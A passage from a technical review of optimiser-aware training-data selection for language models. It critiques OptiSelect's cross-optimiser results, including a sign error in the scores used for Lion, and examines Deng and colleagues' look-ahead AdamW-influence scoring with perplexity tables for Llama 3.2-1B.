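| Sophia (scales by estimated curvature) | 0.028 | 0.023 |
| Lion (uses only the sign of the momentum) | 0.018 | −0.004 |
| D-Muon (a version of Muon) | −0.015 | 0.049 |

Each run used a single seed, so the smaller differences may be noise. The gains for the first two optimisers, which both use the frozen Adam scaling, are much larger.

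The paper explains the pattern by how widely an optimiser's scores spread. It predicts that keeping the top half of the texts should lower the validation loss by an extra 0.80 standard deviations of the scores. This assumes that the scores are normally distributed and that they equal the true effects. The measured average score of the selected texts was close to the predicted value, but this tests only the first assumption, because any normally distributed numbers, even random ones, would pass the same check.

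The comparison of spreads between AdamW and SGD also depends on the scale of the loss. It uses the same learning rate for both, so AdamW's scores spread more widely whenever typical gradients are smaller than 1. Multiplying the loss by a large enough constant would make SGD's scores spread more widely instead, without changing AdamW's training, apart from the effect of $\epsilon$.

The result for Lion may have a simpler explanation, which is a sign error in the scores used. According to the theory, Lion's exact scores hardly differ because a single candidate rarely changes the sign of the momentum. But the experiments used a linear substitute, which multiplies each candidate's gradient by the sign of the previous momentum. This gives the wrong sign for every parameter with negative momentum. For example, if the momentum, the candidate's gradient and the validation gradient are all −1 for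 some parameter, the candidate pushes that parameter in the helpful direction but its score is −1. The substitute is also perfectly additive, which illustrates the caution in *OptiSelect* that an additive score needn't be an exact attribution.

A more useful experiment holds the optimiser fixed and changes only the scoring formula. With AdamW, AdamW's scaling worked best. With D-Muon, both AdamW's scaling and unscaled gradients worked better than the scaling meant to match D-Muon. If fidelity to the optimiser alone determined success, the matching score should have worked best. But the D-Muon score was itself a low-compute approximation that keeps the parts of a gradient the ideal update would ignore, which may explain why it did worse.

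These runs recomputed the validation gradient only every 1,000 steps, so most scores used a gradient from a much earlier model. Selection still worked well under AdamW, which is another sign that it doesn't require an accurate one-step estimate.

The gains also require extra computation, because scoring twice as many texts takes a forward and backward pass on each. *OptiSelect* found that ordinary training on all the texts did better under every optimiser. Selection reached a lower loss for the same number of training steps, but a higher loss for the same number of tokens read.

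### Looking several steps ahead

Deng and colleagues also trained with AdamW throughout and compared scoring formulas. At each step, their online method estimates how a candidate would affect the validation loss $K$ steps later:

$$\text{score}_i = g_{\text{val}}(\theta_t)\cdot \dot\theta_{t+K+1}$$

Here $\dot\theta$ is the parameter derivative that AdamW-influence carries forward through later steps. Setting $K$ to zero gives the exact one-step derivative. The offline version completes a training run, scores the examples over the whole run, and then trains again on the best-scoring ones.

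Carrying the derivative forward requires the gradients and curvature of batches that training hasn't reached yet. The published pseudocode doesn't show where these come from. One option is to reuse values from the current step.

The table gives test perplexity, a measure of prediction error where lower is better, for Llama 3.2-1B fine-tuned on 1% of an instruction dataset. The validation gradient came from 16 multilingual questions. "Full" means training changed all the weights.

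| Scoring method | Full, half kept | Full, 80% kept | LoRA, half kept | LoRA, 80% kept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TracIn, offline | 2.152 | 2.175 | 1.955 | 1.910 |
| Gradient descent version, online | 2.029 | 2.055 | 1.810 | 1.872 |
| AdamW-influence, offline | 1.957 | 1.939 | 1.868 | 1.872 |
| AdamW-influence, online | 1.886 | 1.933 | 1.764 | 1.859 |

The online AdamW version has the lowest perplexity in every column. Comparing it with the online gradient descent version comes closest to isolating the effect of Adam-aware scoring, because both select data during training and both train the model with AdamW. The AdamW version has a clear advantage with full fine-tuning on half the data (perplexity of 1.886 against 2.029), but with LoRA on 80% of the data, the advantage is about the size of the reported uncertainty. As in the replay tests, the Adam version includes momentum and the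 denominator's response, so the result doesn't show how well a frozen denominator would do. The table has no row for random selection, so we can't tell how much any of the methods helped.

On the small fully connected digit classifier, Deng and colleagues tried $K$ values of 2, 5, 10 and 25. The best value rose as the learning rate fell:

| Learning rate | Best $K$ |
| --- | --- |
| $10^{-2}$ | 5 |
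| $10^{-3}$ | 10 |
| $10^{-4}$ | 25 |

They attribute this to a trade-off. A longer look-ahead includes more of an example's effect but accumulates more approximation error, and the error grows more slowly at a low learning rate. At a learning rate of $10^{-4}$, the best look-ahead was the longest one tested, so an even longer one might have done better.

Any improvement in the ranking from a longer look-ahead has to come from the second moment or from changes in later gradients, because momentum alone doesn't change the ranking. With $\beta_1 = 0.9$ and constant denominators, 47% of an example's effect through the first moment has occurred by $K=5$ and 94% by $K=25$, but these percentages are the same for every candidate and every parameter.

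The trend may not carry over to other models. For Llama, Deng and colleagues chose a $K$ of only 2 based on validation performance, although the learning rates were $4\times10^{-5}$ and $2\times10^{-6}$ for full fine-tuning. The Llama scores used random masks of 256 coordinates, which shrink the estimated change in later gradients unless the code corrects for it. Without that correction, a longer look-ahead would have added little.
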